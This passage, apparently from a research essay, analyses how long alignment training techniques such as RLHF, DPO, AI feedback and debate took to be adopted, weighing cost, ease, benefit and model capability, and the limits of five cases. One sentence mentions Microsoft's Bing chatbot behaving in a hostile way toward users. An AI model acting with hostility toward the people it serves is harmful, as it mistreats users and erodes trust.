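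Small technical obstacles can also delay a technique that looks easy. DPO has fewer parts than RLHF because it needs no separate reward model. The paper introducing DPO appeared in May 2023, but Lambert recalls no clearly influential model trained with it until that autumn, when developers found that DPO needed much smaller adjustments at each training step. None of the three predictors would have revealed that one badly chosen setting would cause a delay of several months.

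Developers sometimes drop a technique after adopting it, which the basic Bass model does not allow for. For Llama 2, Meta trained its reward model on how strongly labellers preferred one answer, as well as on which answer they preferred. Meta stopped using the strength of preference in Llama 3's reward model because the benefit had shrunk.

### Models had to be good enough first

A fourth factor, the capability of the underlying model, may explain more than any of these three. Some techniques do not work until the model is capable enough, as Christiano's unpromising 2017 prototype on text suggests. AI feedback, for example, needs a model that can follow written instructions and judge an answer.

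Debate seems to be a more extreme case. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to start with human feedback on language models and then go beyond it with debate. Christiano expected debate, and related methods that split a task into parts, to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He later said he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Cheaper labels would not have helped much if the debaters were too weak to make useful arguments.

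The lags of five years and three months differ partly because one technique was closer to finished than the other when its paper came out. The Atari paper appeared when its method worked on games but not yet on text. *Constitutional AI* appeared when its method already worked on an assistant much like the one Anthropic released three months later.

### What people expected at the time

Christiano left the clearest record of a planned schedule. In 2017 he aimed to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them with parts of a task, around the end of 2018. He later wrote that both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

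The publication dates are roughly consistent with this. If he made the plan in June 2017 and meant to finish by June 2018, he allowed 12 months. The first language-model paper appeared in September 2019, after 27 months, or 2.3 times as long. The closest match to the second goal is the project on summarising books, published in September 2021. That took 51 months instead of 18, or 2.8 times as long.

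A forecaster could not have used the factor of 2.5 in 2017, because Christiano worked it out afterwards. It also measures how long his own team took to build something, not how quickly other companies would copy it. Still, he erred in the opposite direction from those who thought the approach impractical, expecting it sooner than it came.

Other dated predictions are scarce. The forecasts that Benjamin Todd and Epoch AI scored mostly concerned test scores, revenue and the wider economy. The most relevant statements come from people arguing about RLHF after ChatGPT appeared.

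The slogan "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was popular among developers of open models in 2023. It meant that training on example answers was enough, without comparisons between answers. Lambert says this was wrong, because from late 2023 developers needed some form of preference training to release a competitive model. He built an RLHF team, so he is not a neutral judge, but later reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba support him. However, much of this training used DPO and AI labels, so a prediction that RLHF would become universal in its original form would have been only partly right.

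In February 2023, Habryka made the more specific prediction that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix its hostile Bing chatbot. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried more training on examples instead, the chatbot would still fail in much worse ways than ChatGPT. Settling the bet would require knowing how Microsoft changed the training.

### How much can five techniques show?

Only two of the five lags have usable dates. With two cases, a predictor that has nothing to do with adoption has a 50% chance of putting them in the right order. If we try three such predictors, independent of one another, the chance that at least one gets the order right is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. Cost correctly ranks AI feedback ahead of human comparisons, but this is almost no evidence that cost drives adoption.

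Five complete lags would be better, though still few. Five techniques can be ordered in 120 ways, so a predictor unrelated to the lags would get the whole order right by chance less than 1% of the time, and at least one of three such predictors would do so about 2.5% of the time. A statistical model that used all three predictors would have to estimate four numbers from five cases, leaving almost no data to test it.

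The cases are not independent. Christiano helped develop both human comparisons and debate, OpenAI researchers worked on most of the five techniques, and ChatGPT affected every developer at once. The ratings for commercial benefit and ease also come from people who know which techniques succeeded. In a fairer test, raters would score a few dozen techniques, including minor ones such as Meta's abandoned feature, using only the original papers. Their scores would then be compared with the adoption dates that developers disclosed.
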